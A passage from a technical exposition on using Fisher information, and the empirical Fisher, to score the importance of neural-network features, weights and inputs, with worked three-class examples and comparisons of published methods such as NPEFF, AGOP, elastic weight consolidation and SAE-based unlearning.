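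This derivation holds only if the outputs are sampled from the model's predicted distribution. Using the outputs in the data instead gives the empirical Fisher. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) argues that the empirical Fisher may carry no useful information about curvature.

If several quantities change at once, by amounts that form a vector $\delta$, the same argument gives

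$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_p\big[\nabla \ln p_y\,(\nabla \ln p_y)^\top\big].$$

Each diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix $F$ is the Fisher information of one quantity alone. Each off-diagonal entry measures how the derivatives for a pair of quantities vary together.

### The softmax formula

For the logits of a softmax, the matrix has a simple form. The derivative of $\ln p_y$ with respect to logit $k$ is $1 - p_k$ if $y = k$ and $-p_k$ otherwise. Averaging the products of these derivatives gives $F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, where $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the three-class example,

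$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 0.21 & -0.14 & -0.07 \\ -0.14 & 0.16 & -0.02 \\ -0.07 & -0.02 & 0.09 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Let $a$ now be the list of amounts that a feature adds to the logits. Removing the feature changes the logits by $-a$, and the quadratic form becomes

$$a^\top F a = \sum_y p_y a_y^2 - \Big(\sum_y p_y a_y\Big)^2 = \mathrm{Var}_p(a).$$

The estimated change in output from removing a feature is therefore half the variance of its contributions to the logits, weighted by the model's probabilities. A feature that adds 5 to every logit has no variance and scores zero, which is correct because a uniform shift does not change the softmax output.

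A feature that adds $a$ to a single logit scores $\tfrac{1}{2}a^2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is that output's probability. Adding 1 to the logit scores 0.125 nats when $p = 0.5$, but only 0.0005 nats when $p = 0.001$. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, averaged the half-variance over about 537 million tokens to score the connections of a one-layer language model. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model keep the probability of "utions" low, so this connection scores about a thousand times lower than the token's highest-scoring ones.

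When a feature acts directly on the logits, the exact divergence is $\mathbb{E}_p[a] + \ln \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-a}]$. The half-variance is the first term in its expansion. The next term depends on how skewed the contributions are, and adding it raises the estimate in the three-class example from 0.105 to 0.119.

### Improving the estimate of the loss

The same algebra explains why the first-order estimate of the loss was too low by 0.116 for every label frequency. If a feature acts directly on the logits and the label is $y$, removing the feature raises the loss by exactly

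$$\underbrace{a_y - \mathbb{E}_p[a]}_{g} + \mathrm{KL}.$$

The gate derivative contains everything that depends on the label but leaves out the KL divergence, which is 0.116. Half the Fisher information accounts for 0.105 of this, which is why the second-order estimates came so close to the exact changes.

For features deeper in the network, the correction is less reliable. *The limited-memory recursive variational Gaussian approximation (L-RVGA)* (2023) divides the second derivative of the loss into the Fisher term and a second term, the curvature of the logits multiplied by the prediction error. The second term averages to zero if the labels on each input occur as often as the model predicts, but otherwise it may not. Half the Fisher information is always the correct second-order term for the KL divergence, but it is correct for the loss only if the model's probabilities are right or the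 logits respond linearly to the gate.

### Inputs, activations and weights

To score anything earlier in the network, we need to know how it affects the logits. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the quantities of interest. A small change $\delta$ in those quantities changes the logits by about $J\delta$, so the Fisher matrix for the quantities themselves is

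$$F_u = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J.$$

Mathematicians call this operation a pullback. *FishBack* (2026) notes that the result is also the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which some training algorithms use to approximate the curvature of the loss.

The pullback to activations scores neurons, attention heads and sparse autoencoder latents by how much the model's predictions would change if we replaced their values. Picozzi tested this pullback with small changes to activations in 99 combinations of model, depth and task across 11 language models. The measured divergence was between 0.948 and 1.224 times the estimated divergence, with a median ratio of 1.000. The pullback to weights scores a weight $w$ by $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2F_{ww}$, the estimated divergence from setting that weight to zero.

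Pulling the Fisher information back to the inputs gives each pixel or token a score. A token enters a language model as an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and it is not obvious which change to this list counts as removing the token. Liu and colleagues instead average the divergence over small random changes of a fixed length in every direction. This average is proportional to the trace of the token's Fisher matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. To save compute, they use only the direction in the last hidden state that affects the predictions most, which takes one backward pass. The score measures sensitivity to a small disturbance, so it can differ from the effect of deleting the token.

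The whole Jacobian for the logits of Qwen3-0.6B would have more than a billion entries per prompt, but we can compute the score without it. In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) calculate $J\delta$ directly in one pass through the network and then take its variance under $p$, but this takes a separate pass for each feature, as ablation does. To score all the features at once, we can draw an output from the model's predictions, backpropagate its log-probability and square every gate derivative. Each draw takes one backward pass, but the estimate is noisy because it depends on which outputs we draw.

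Many changes to the input also have no effect on the output to this order. The next-token prediction depends on the input only through the last hidden state, which has 1,024 coordinates in Qwen3-0.6B. A nine-token message has 9,216 input coordinates, so at least 8,192 independent directions have zero Fisher information. Cavanagh and colleagues caution that a direction with no effect at one point can have an effect further along.

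### What the diagonal leaves out

A model with a billion weights has a Fisher matrix with $10^{18}$ entries, so researchers usually keep only the diagonal. This loses nothing when we remove one feature, since only that feature's diagonal entry matters. When we remove several features together, the off-diagonal entries for pairs of those features matter too. The table shows three cases from the three-class example, with values in nats. The diagonal estimate is the sum of the two features' separate scores.

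| What the two features add | Diagonal estimate | Full quadratic form | Exact divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 each to the first logit | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.116 |
| 1 and −1 to the first logit | 0.210 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to the first logit and 1 to the second | 0.185 | 0.045 | 0.059 |

With two identical features, the diagonal gives half of the full estimate, and with ten it would give a tenth. Deleting features in order of their diagonal scores could therefore remove a whole group of similar features that each look unimportant. When features oppose each other, the diagonal overstates the damage from removing them together and could lead us to keep a pair whose effects cancel out.

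The same problem arises if we keep only the diagonal of the softmax matrix. A feature that adds 1 to all three logits would then score (0.21 + 0.16 + 0.09)/2 = 0.23, although removing it doesn't change the output probabilities. Turner and colleagues found that this approximation tracked the effect on the loss less well than the full variance did.

### Changing coordinates

We can describe the same activations in different coordinates, for example by the sum and difference of two neurons instead of their separate values. If the old coordinates equal an invertible matrix $A$ times the new ones, a change $\delta$ becomes $A^{-1}\delta$ and the Fisher matrix becomes $A^\top F A$. In the quadratic form, these factors cancel:

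$$(A^{-1}\delta)^\top (A^\top F A)(A^{-1}\delta) = \delta^\top F\,\delta.$$

The full quadratic form must give the same value however we describe the activations, because the change in the network's output does not depend on the description. The diagonal estimate can change with the description. Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 0.5 and add it to the first logit. Their diagonal scores sum to 0.053. If we describe them by their sum, which is 1, and their difference, which is 0, the scores are 0.105 and 0, so the diagonal estimate doubles. The full quadratic form gives 0.105 in both descriptions.

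A feature's Fisher score does not depend on the feature's units, because rescaling the feature leaves the gate derivative unchanged. The trace that Liu and colleagues use does depend on units. If we stretched one coordinate of the embedding and adjusted the network to compensate, random disturbances of a fixed length would have a different average effect on the output.

One response is to look for coordinates in which the matrix is diagonal. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, transform each layer's activations to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. They then collect the Jacobians from that layer to the next over the whole dataset and rotate the activations to line up with the directions that most affect the next layer. They drop directions with almost no effect, and the average of $J^\top J$ is diagonal in the new coordinates. The method isolated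 relevant features in a network trained on modular addition and in a small image classifier. In two small language models, however, the new features were no easier to interpret than principal components, so making the matrix diagonal does not guarantee meaningful coordinates.

### The average gradient outer product

The Fisher matrix takes another familiar form when a network predicts a number instead of a class. Suppose the prediction is $f(x)$ and the outcome has Gaussian noise with a fixed variance $\sigma^2$. If the prediction moves by $\Delta f$, the KL divergence is exactly $(\Delta f)^2/2\sigma^2$, and the Fisher matrix for the inputs is $\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top/\sigma^2$. Averaging over $n$ inputs and dropping the constant gives the average gradient outer product:

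$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top.$$

Each diagonal entry is the average squared derivative of the prediction with respect to one input. For networks with several outputs, $J^\top J$ replaces the product of gradients.

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, used this matrix to find what a network relied on to detect lipstick in photographs of faces. The network was 90.79% accurate, but the largest diagonal entries were for pixels around the eyes. When they replaced everyone's lips with those of one person, accuracy fell by only 3.66 percentage points. Replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22 points, to slightly above chance, which confirmed that the network had learned the shortcut indicated by the averaged score.

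They also propose that training makes $W^\top W$, where $W$ holds the weights of a layer, proportional to the average gradient outer product with respect to the layer's input. $W^\top W$ describes how strongly the layer responds to each direction in its input. Across 121 classification tasks, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. They prove the relationship only for certain simplified forms of training, and *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) constructs a case in which the weights that minimise the loss give a $W^\top W$ almost uncorrelated with the average gradient outer product, so the weights are not a safe substitute for the gradients. The average gradient outer product with respect to the network's inputs also does not determine its hidden representations. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026)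 describes networks that fit the same function exactly, and so have the same matrix, but have different hidden representations.

For classifiers, the Gaussian and softmax versions can give different results. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) scores pixels by the average squared gradient of the predicted class's output. In the three-class example, the derivative of the first logit with respect to the gate is 1 whether the first class has a probability of 0.7 or 0.999. The softmax Fisher information falls from 0.21 to 0.001 between these two cases, because the same small change to the logit changes a confident model's probabilities much less.

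### Finding features with per-example Fisher matrices

The Fisher matrix can also help discover features that nobody has defined in advance. *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization* (Matena and Raffel, 2023) starts from the idea that two examples rely on the same part of a model if their predictions are sensitive to the same weight changes. Its method, NPEFF, calculates a Fisher matrix over the weights for each example and identifies patterns that recur across examples.

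These matrices are far too large to store, so NPEFF represents each one by a short list of gradients, one for each possible output, scaled by the square root of that output's probability. Random projection then compresses each gradient while approximately preserving the inner products between gradients. In most of the experiments, on a model with 360 million parameters, this reduced each gradient to 16,192 numbers. The method then approximates the matrix for example $i$ as

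$$F(x_i) \approx \sum_j W_{ij}\,h_j h_j^\top, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0.$$

Each $h_j$ is a direction in the compressed weight space, and $W_{ij}$ measures how much of it is present in example $i$. Matena and Raffel interpret component $j$ by reading the examples with the largest $W_{ij}$. To test the component, they reconstruct the corresponding direction in the original weight space and shift the model's weights along it. If the component is real, the predictions should change most on the examples with large $W_{ij}$. Matena and Raffel report that such shifts can selectively disrupt a component's role.

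The full Fisher matrix can capture features that a single gradient misses because they affect less likely outputs. Suppose a feature in the three-class example adds 1 to the second logit and subtracts 2 from the third. The gate derivative for the predicted class is exactly zero, but the Fisher information is 0.6, and removing the feature causes a divergence of 0.41 nats. Matena and Raffel tested a version of NPEFF that uses only the gradient for the predicted class. It performed about as well as the full version when there were few classes, but it missed some of the factors behind a prediction as the number of classes grew.

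NPEFF does not rank features by importance. It scales every example's matrix to the same size so that a few unusual examples don't dominate the fit, but this scaling discards the information about how sensitive each prediction is.

### Harmful features and large changes

The Fisher score measures how much a feature affects the output, whether or not the effect is useful. In the three-class example, the score is 0.105 regardless of how often the first class is correct, but that frequency determines whether removing the feature raises or lowers the average loss.

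Turner and colleagues therefore measured the effect on the loss separately for a sample of 1,111 connections. Those with the very highest Fisher scores all lowered the loss, while some with moderate scores lowered it and others raised it. Turner and colleagues suggest that training puts strong pressure on the connections that affect the output most, correcting them if they are harmful, and much less pressure on the rest. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single model with 2.9 million parameters.

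The score is also local, so saturation distorts it as it does first-order scores. When one feature contributes 10 to the logit of a class with probability 0.999, half the Fisher information is 0.05 nats, but removing the feature causes a divergence of 3.13 nats.

Even replacing one token can change a prompt too much for the Fisher matrix at that prompt to estimate the divergence well. Cavanagh and colleagues made 50 versions of each of 200 messages to a bank's chatbot by replacing one token. For each message, they compared the Fisher estimates with the actual divergences between all pairs of versions. The average rank correlation was 0.40 in both Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2 small when they evaluated the Fisher matrix at only one of the two prompts. It rose to 0.84 in Qwen3-0.6B and 0.91 in GPT-2 small when they averaged the estimated distance over six points on the line between the prompts. GPT-2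 small was typically about four times as sensitive near the middle of the line as at its ends, probably because the points in between do not correspond to any real token.

The harder practical task is to predict, from the original message alone, how rewording it will change the output. In Qwen3-0.6B, the Fisher score had a rank correlation of 0.22 with the actual effects, hardly better than the 0.21 for plain distance between embeddings. In GPT-2 small, the correlations were 0.35 for the Fisher score and 0.06 for embedding distance. Averaging the score along the path from the original message to the reworded one corrects much of the error but saves no compute, because running the model once on the reworded message gives the exact answer.

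We can sometimes avoid part of the approximation for changes inside a network. A connection may matter because it keeps a feature switched off, but a linear estimate gives that connection a score of zero because the feature's gradient is zero while it is off. Turner and colleagues calculate exactly how the feature's activation would change without the connection, including whether it would switch on. They convert that change into a change in the logits and use the half-variance only for the final step from logits to probabilities.

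## The empirical Fisher and what its labels change

The Fisher information averages squared gate derivatives over outputs drawn from the model's own predictions. The empirical Fisher averages the same squares over the labels in the data. For $N$ inputs $x_n$ with labels $y_n$, the two scores of a gate are

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_{y} p(y\mid x_n)\,g(x_n,y)^2, \qquad \tilde F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} g(x_n,y_n)^2.$$

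The second formula replaces the first formula's sum over all outputs with one label per input. It would be a sampling estimate of the first if the labels were drawn from $p(y\mid x_n)$, but the labels in a dataset follow the true frequencies, which may differ. A larger dataset reduces the noise in the empirical Fisher but does not remove this difference.

In the three-class example, $g^2$ is 0.09 when the first class occurs and 0.49 when either other class occurs. If the first class occurs with frequency $f$, the empirical Fisher is $0.09f + 0.49(1-f)$, or $0.49 - 0.4f$. The Fisher information is 0.21 for every $f$.

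| How often the first class is correct | Fisher information | Empirical Fisher | KL divergence after removal | Mean change in loss | Mean squared change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.116 | 0.416 | 0.173 |
| 70% (as the model predicts) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.223 |
| 50% | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.116 | −0.084 | 0.257 |
| 40% | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.116 | −0.184 | 0.274 |

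Half the empirical Fisher is a good estimate of the KL divergence only in the second row, where the labels match the predictions. The empirical Fisher is a worse guide to the change in loss, because it is lowest when the feature is most useful and rises as the feature becomes harmful. It does follow the mean squared change in loss, shown in the last column. The gate derivative is the first-order estimate of how much removing the feature changes the loss on one example, so its square estimates the square of that change.

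### Conflicting names

Statisticians use "empirical Fisher" for a different quantity than machine-learning researchers do. Kunstner, Hennig and Balles describe both conventions in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*.

| Inputs from | Outputs from | Name in statistics | Name in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true distribution | The model | Fisher | – |
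| The data | The model | Empirical Fisher | Fisher |
| The data | The labels | – | Empirical Fisher |

Statisticians call the Fisher "empirical" when its inputs are a sample. In machine learning, the inputs are nearly always a sample, and "empirical" means that the outputs come from the sample too. Kunstner and colleagues consider the statistical usage more accurate but adopt the machine learning one because their readers know it.

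Many papers call the empirical Fisher simply "the Fisher". *Less is MoE* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2026) scores parts of mixture-of-experts models, which are language models that send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks. It starts from the KL divergence and the Fisher matrix, then replaces the model's outputs with the correct answers from the data and calls the result "the Fisher". *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) does the same, on the grounds that the version with data labels is the standard choice for measuring the importance of weights. Readers can only safely tell which quantity a paper reports by checking whether the outputs it uses come from the model or the data.

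### The Gauss–Newton argument

Natural gradient descent is a training method that multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, so that the size of a step reflects how much the model's predictions change. Many researchers had used the empirical Fisher in place of this matrix, and Kunstner and colleagues examined two arguments for doing so.

One argument is that the empirical Fisher is a generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, and so a valid approximation to the curvature of the loss. A Gauss–Newton matrix treats the loss as an outer function applied to an inner function. It keeps the curvature of the outer function and drops the term that multiplies the inner function's curvature by the outer function's slope. In the usual version, the inner function gives the logits and the outer function's slope is the prediction error. The dropped term therefore shrinks with the model's errors,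 and Kunstner and colleagues prove a bound on it.

The empirical Fisher fits the definition if the inner function gives the label's probability $p_y$ and the outer function is $-\ln p_y$. The outer function's slope is then $-1/p_y$, which is at least 1 in size because a probability is at most 1, so a good fit does not make the dropped term negligible.

In the three-class example, when the label is the first class, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the gate is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, but the empirical Fisher is 0.09, about 57% too low. This relative error grows as the model improves. When the model gives the first class a probability of 0.99, the second derivative is 0.0099 and the empirical Fisher is 0.0001, about 99% too low.

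Least-squares regression has the same problem in a simpler form. Suppose the network predicts a number $f(x)$ and the loss is half the squared residual, where the residual is $r_n = f(x_n) - y_n$. The two matrices, written as sums over the data, are

$$F = \sum_n \nabla f(x_n)\,\nabla f(x_n)^\top, \qquad \tilde F = \sum_n r_n^2\,\nabla f(x_n)\,\nabla f(x_n)^\top.$$

The Fisher matrix is again the average gradient outer product, up to a constant factor. The empirical Fisher also weights each example by its squared residual, so an example with a residual of 2 counts 400 times as much as one with a residual of 0.1. If one feature changes only the first example's prediction, by 0.5, and another changes only the second's, by 1, their Fisher scores are 0.25 and 1 respectively, but their empirical Fisher scores are 1 and 0.01. When the model fits every example exactly, the empirical Fisher is zero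 for all features.

### The argument from a good fit

The other argument is that the empirical Fisher approaches the Fisher matrix once training has found a good model. Kunstner and colleagues agree that if the labels follow the model's predicted distribution, the Fisher matrix, the empirical Fisher and the Hessian of the loss all coincide on average. But they show that being near a minimum of the loss is not enough to guarantee this. Two further conditions have to hold:

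- Some setting of the weights must reproduce the true probability of every output for every input.
- There must be enough data, relative to the size of the model, for training to find that setting.

Small statistical models often fail the first condition. Kunstner and colleagues fitted logistic regression to artificial data, both when its assumptions held and when they did not. The empirical Fisher matched the Fisher matrix at the minimum when the assumptions held, but could be arbitrarily wrong when they did not, even with a large sample. The models that violated the assumptions were at least 85% accurate, compared with 73% for the one that satisfied them. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the empirical Fisher is close to the Fisher matrix.

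Large neural networks may be flexible enough to meet the first condition, but they tend to fail the second. They can fit their training labels almost perfectly, which brings the gradient on each training example, and therefore the empirical Fisher, close to zero. The predicted probabilities then reflect the particular labels in the training set more than the true frequencies.

Even when both conditions hold, the two matrices agree only near the minimum, because the model's predictions are unlikely to match the true probabilities early in training. Kunstner and colleagues compared the training steps that the two matrices produced on linear models. The empirical Fisher was a good substitute on one classification problem, but on a regression problem with Boston house prices, its steps sometimes pointed almost opposite to those from the Fisher matrix. This is strong evidence against using the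 empirical Fisher to choose training steps, but weaker evidence about importance scores. A training step depends on the inverse of the whole matrix, while a ranking usually depends only on the order of the diagonal entries.

### Which features gain from the labels

The main effect of data labels on importance scores is to favour features that are active on examples the model predicts badly. For example, two features might each add 1 to the logit of the correct class. The common feature is active on every input, and the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.95. The rare feature is active on one input in a hundred, where the model gives the correct class a probability of only 0.2.

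| Feature | Fisher information | Empirical Fisher | KL divergence after removal | Rise in loss after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.0475 | 0.0025 | 0.0324 | 0.082 |
| Rare | 0.0016 | 0.0064 | 0.0006 | 0.009 |

The empirical Fisher ranks the rare feature first, although removing the common one changes the predictions about fifty times as much and the loss nearly ten times as much. The rare feature's gate derivative is 0.8 when it is active, compared with 0.05 for the common feature. The empirical Fisher squares these derivatives, so their ratio of 16 becomes 256, which outweighs the rare feature being active only a hundredth as often.

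Wrong labels have a similar effect. Suppose a model correctly gives a class a probability of 0.99 on a set of inputs, but annotators mislabelled 5% of them. A feature that adds 1 to the logit of that class has an empirical Fisher of 0.049, and the mislabelled examples contribute 99.8% of it. With the same predictions and correct labels, the empirical Fisher would be 0.0001, which is several hundred times smaller. The Fisher information is 0.0099 in both cases because it depends on the model's predictions and not on the labels.

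Surprising labels bias the score when they occur more or less often than the model predicts. In text scored by a calibrated language model, tokens with low predicted probability often occur, but they occur as often as the model predicts, so the average score is unbiased. Someone searching for the features involved in a model's mistakes might want the extra weight on badly predicted examples, but it is a disadvantage when the aim is to find what the model depends on in its ordinary predictions.

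### The case for the empirical Fisher

The usual defence of the empirical Fisher begins with the point that it takes less computation than the exact Fisher. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) recounts an argument by Chaudhry and colleagues that the exact Fisher information takes too much computation because it needs a separate gradient for every class. For a language model, that would mean tens of thousands of gradients per prediction, whereas the empirical Fisher needs one.

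Kunstner and colleagues reply that sampling a single label from the model's predictions also takes only one gradient per input and gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the Fisher information. The empirical Fisher therefore has no computational advantage for scoring a finished model. During training, however, the gradients for the data labels are already available, and a sampled label requires another backward pass. This is probably why *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2024) describes the sampled version as requiring more computation, even though it also calls the empirical Fisher a questionable approximation.

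A better defence is that the empirical Fisher measures something useful in its own right. For any set of labels,

$$\mathbb{E}[g^2] = \mathrm{Var}(g) + \big(\mathbb{E}[g]\big)^2.$$

When the first class in the running example is correct 40% of the time, the variance is 0.24 and the squared mean is 0.09, so the empirical Fisher is 0.33. At the end of training, the mean gradient and the first-order score both fall to zero, but the variance can still be large, because strengthening the feature would reduce the loss on some examples and weakening it would reduce the loss on others. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that this information about the gradients' spread may explain why training methods based on the empirical Fisher work well in practice. They call the name "empirical Fisher" a "fateful historical misnomer" and would prefer to describe the quantity as the second moment of the gradient.

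*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) shows that under a change of coordinates, the empirical Fisher transforms in the same way as the Fisher matrix, while the Hessian generally does not. A gate's empirical Fisher score therefore does not depend on the feature's units, and its bias comes entirely from the labels.

The remaining defence is that the bias may be small in a well-fitted model. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization*, trace the limitations of some earlier work to confusion between the Fisher matrix, the Hessian and the covariance of the gradients. But their measurements give the defence some support. According to *Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), they found that the covariance and the Hessian were roughly proportional,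 with a high cosine similarity, though not equal. The same paper cites evidence that curvature and gradient variance match closely in an image classifier and reasonably well in a transformer.

A wrong scale would not change the ranking if the scores were proportional, but a high cosine similarity is little evidence of how the many features with small scores are ordered, because the largest entries dominate it. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, argue that even proportionality requires conditions that deep networks typically violate. They find that the covariance of SGD noise follows the average of the squared Hessians of individual examples, whereas the ordinary Hessian is the average of the Hessians themselves. If so, the empirical Fisher would tend to exaggerate the gap between features with high and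 low curvature, and it would favour a feature with high curvature on a few examples over one with moderate curvature on all of them.

A larger dataset can also bring the empirical Fisher closer to the Fisher information, but it doesn't guarantee a good approximation. *Affect and Effect* (2026), which trains networks to recognise emotions from recordings of brain activity, found that the approximation improved as the sample grew and needed at least about 500 examples. That number is specific to those models and data. With 500 labels from the three-class example, 40% of them in the first class, the empirical Fisher would still be 0.33 instead of 0.21.

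### Implementations in use

Researchers compute "the Fisher" in several ways that give different numbers. van de Ven compares those used in elastic weight consolidation, a method for training a network on a new task without erasing what it learned on an old one. The method adds a penalty to the new loss,

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_{ii}\,\big(\theta_i - \hat\theta_i\big)^2,$$

where $\hat\theta_i$ is the value of weight $i$ after the old task, $F_{ii}$ is the weight's diagonal Fisher entry on the old data, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Weights that mattered for the old task become harder to change. The paper that introduced the method did not explain how to calculate $F_{ii}$, and others filled the gap in different ways.

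The table lists the main implementations, with their average value in the three-class example when the first class is correct 40% of the time.

| Implementation | Outputs used | Backward passes | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | All outputs, weighted by the model's probabilities | One per class for each input | 0.21 |
| Sampled labels | One draw from the model per input | One per input | 0.21 |
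| Most likely label | The model's top prediction | One per input | 0.09 |
| Data labels (empirical Fisher) | The label in the data | One per input | 0.33 |
| Squared batch gradients | The labels in the data | One per batch | Depends on batch size |
| Adam's running average | The labels in the data | None after training | Depends on batch size and training history |

The exact method takes less compute with fewer inputs. Van de Ven tries a version with 500 inputs but knows of only one earlier study that implemented elastic weight consolidation this way. With sampled labels, each draw in the example gives 0.09 or 0.49, and the average is 0.21 only over many draws. Kunstner and colleagues point out that drawing many labels for the same input is inefficient because each backward pass repeats most of the same computation. Computing the Jacobian of the logits once and applying the softmax formula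 is more efficient, although common software libraries make this awkward.

Using the model's most likely label removes the sampling noise but adds bias. The model always gives this label its highest probability, so the score is usually too low when the model is confident. In least-squares regression, the most likely output is the prediction itself, so every residual and every score is zero.

Squared batch gradients probably became popular because of how PyTorch, the software library most researchers use to build networks, returns gradients. It normally gives the gradient summed or averaged over a batch of examples, whereas computing the empirical Fisher requires squaring each example's gradient separately. Some programmers square the batch gradient instead, which lets positive and negative gradients cancel. Two popular libraries for continual learning, Avalanche and PyCIL, do this, and van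 de Ven believes this is the most common version in that field.

Adam, the standard training algorithm for large networks, already stores a score of this kind. After each training step $t$, it updates a running average for every weight,

$$v_t = \beta\,v_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\bar g_t^{\,2},$$

where $\bar g_t$ is the average gradient over the current batch. Li and colleagues propose using $v$ in place of the empirical Fisher and call it the "Squisher". Loading it takes less than a second, while calculating the empirical Fisher took them between 2.5 seconds and 14 hours, depending on the application. Besides squaring batch gradients, $v$ includes gradients from earlier versions of the model. At Adam's usual setting of $\beta = 0.999$, gradients more than 1,000 steps old still carry 37% of the weight. The method also requires the optimiser's stored values, which developers rarely publish with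 their models.

Formulas for weights also differ in whether they include the weight's size. To estimate the effect of deleting a weight, we multiply its Fisher entry by half the weight's squared value, as Fisher pruning does. Elastic weight consolidation uses the entry alone, which is correct there because the penalty already contains the squared change in the weight. He and colleagues also use squared gradients alone, but to decide which hidden units to delete. Their score measures sensitivity to changes of a fixed size in the unit's weights, so it can depend on how those weights are scaled, as the raw gradient does.

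### Mean squared activation as a substitute

Some researchers avoid gradients altogether. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, use sparse autoencoder latents for unlearning, which means removing specified knowledge from a model, such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. They score each latent by its mean squared activation and justify this by connecting it to the Fisher information. The gate derivative shows what such a connection requires. For a latent with activation $a$ and gradient $d = \partial \ln p_y/\partial a$,

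$$\mathbb{E}[g^2] = \mathbb{E}[a^2 d^2] = \mathbb{E}[a^2]\,\mathbb{E}[d^2] + \mathrm{Cov}(a^2, d^2).$$

For a single latent, the mean squared activation is proportional to the Fisher information if the gradient's size is unrelated to the activation, which makes the covariance zero. Saturation can violate this condition, because the gradient shrinks as a strongly active latent pushes a class's probability towards 1.

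Even with zero covariance, $\mathbb{E}[d^2]$ can differ between latents. Suppose one latent has an activation of 2 and adds 0.1 to the first logit per unit of activation, while another has an activation of 1 and adds 1 per unit. The first latent ranks higher by squared activation, 4 to 1. But it adds only 0.2 to the logit, and its Fisher information in the three-class example is 0.0084, compared with 0.21 for the second.

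Muhamed and colleagues' own derivation starts from the autoencoder's reconstruction error, not from the language model's predictions. Let $z_i$ be the activation of latent $i$, $r$ the vector of activations that the autoencoder tries to reproduce, and $\hat r$ its reconstruction. The squared gradient of the reconstruction loss with respect to the latent's output weights has a mean of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^2\,\lVert \hat r - r\rVert^2\big].$$

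This is the least-squares form of the empirical Fisher, with each example weighted by its squared residual. It is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[z_i^2]$ only if the residuals are unrelated to the latent's activation. Small residuals limit how large the score can be, but they don't make it proportional to $\mathbb{E}[z_i^2]$. A September 2026 revision of the paper states this explicitly.

The revision obtains exact proportionality by assuming Gaussian noise with a fixed variance $\sigma^2$ and drawing the outputs from that model, as the true Fisher information requires. The squared residuals then have the same expected value for every input, and the latent's total Fisher information is $D\,\mathbb{E}[z_i^2]/\sigma^2$, where $D$ is the number of coordinates in $r$. Because $D/\sigma^2$ is the same for every latent, this result does allow latents to be ranked by how sensitive the reconstruction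 is to the autoencoder's weights. But a latent can matter a great deal for the reconstruction while having little effect on the next token.

To connect the score to the language model's output, Muhamed and colleagues make a further assumption, that the output responds linearly to each latent, with the same sensitivity in every context and with Gaussian noise. If $u_j$ is the change in output per unit of latent $j$, the average KL divergence from setting the latent to zero is

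$$\frac{\lVert u_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}[z_j^2].$$

Here the constant depends on the latent through $u_j$, so activation alone may not rank different latents by their influence, as the revised paper accepts. The formula does support comparing one latent's influence across two kinds of text. Muhamed and colleagues divide a latent's mean squared activation on the text they want the model to forget by its mean squared activation on other text, which cancels the unknown constant. Under their assumptions, the ratio measures how much more the latent matters for the first kind of text than for the second. A latent with a high ratio could still have a negligible effect on both.

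Activation size can still be a fair guide to a latent's effect. Picozzi set latents to zero one at a time in Pythia-410M, in 303 combinations of latent and context, and measured the resulting KL divergence. Activation size had a rank correlation of 0.896 with the divergence, and squared activation would have the same rank correlation because squaring preserves the order. The Fisher estimate had a correlation of 0.997. These results come from 57 latents in one autoencoder, and they compare effects in individual contexts, whereas Muhamed and colleagues average over a dataset.

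## Statistical noise in gradient-based estimates

Every score in the preceding sections is an average that researchers estimate from a finite sample of inputs, and usually of labels too. The number of examples needed for a reliable estimate varies widely. In the three-class example, one score needs about 80 labels and another about 8,000. If a feature is active on only one input in a hundred, these numbers grow at least a hundredfold.

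### Noise and approximation error

Some of the noise comes from which inputs are sampled, and some from the labels that come with them. Some methods add more by drawing random perturbations or random points on a path. For integrated gradients in the three-class example, with labels that match the model's predictions, about 140 random points give a standard error of 5%. The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate over repeated samples. Two evenly spaced points give a score within 0.4% of the exact one, so there is little reason to choose the points at random.

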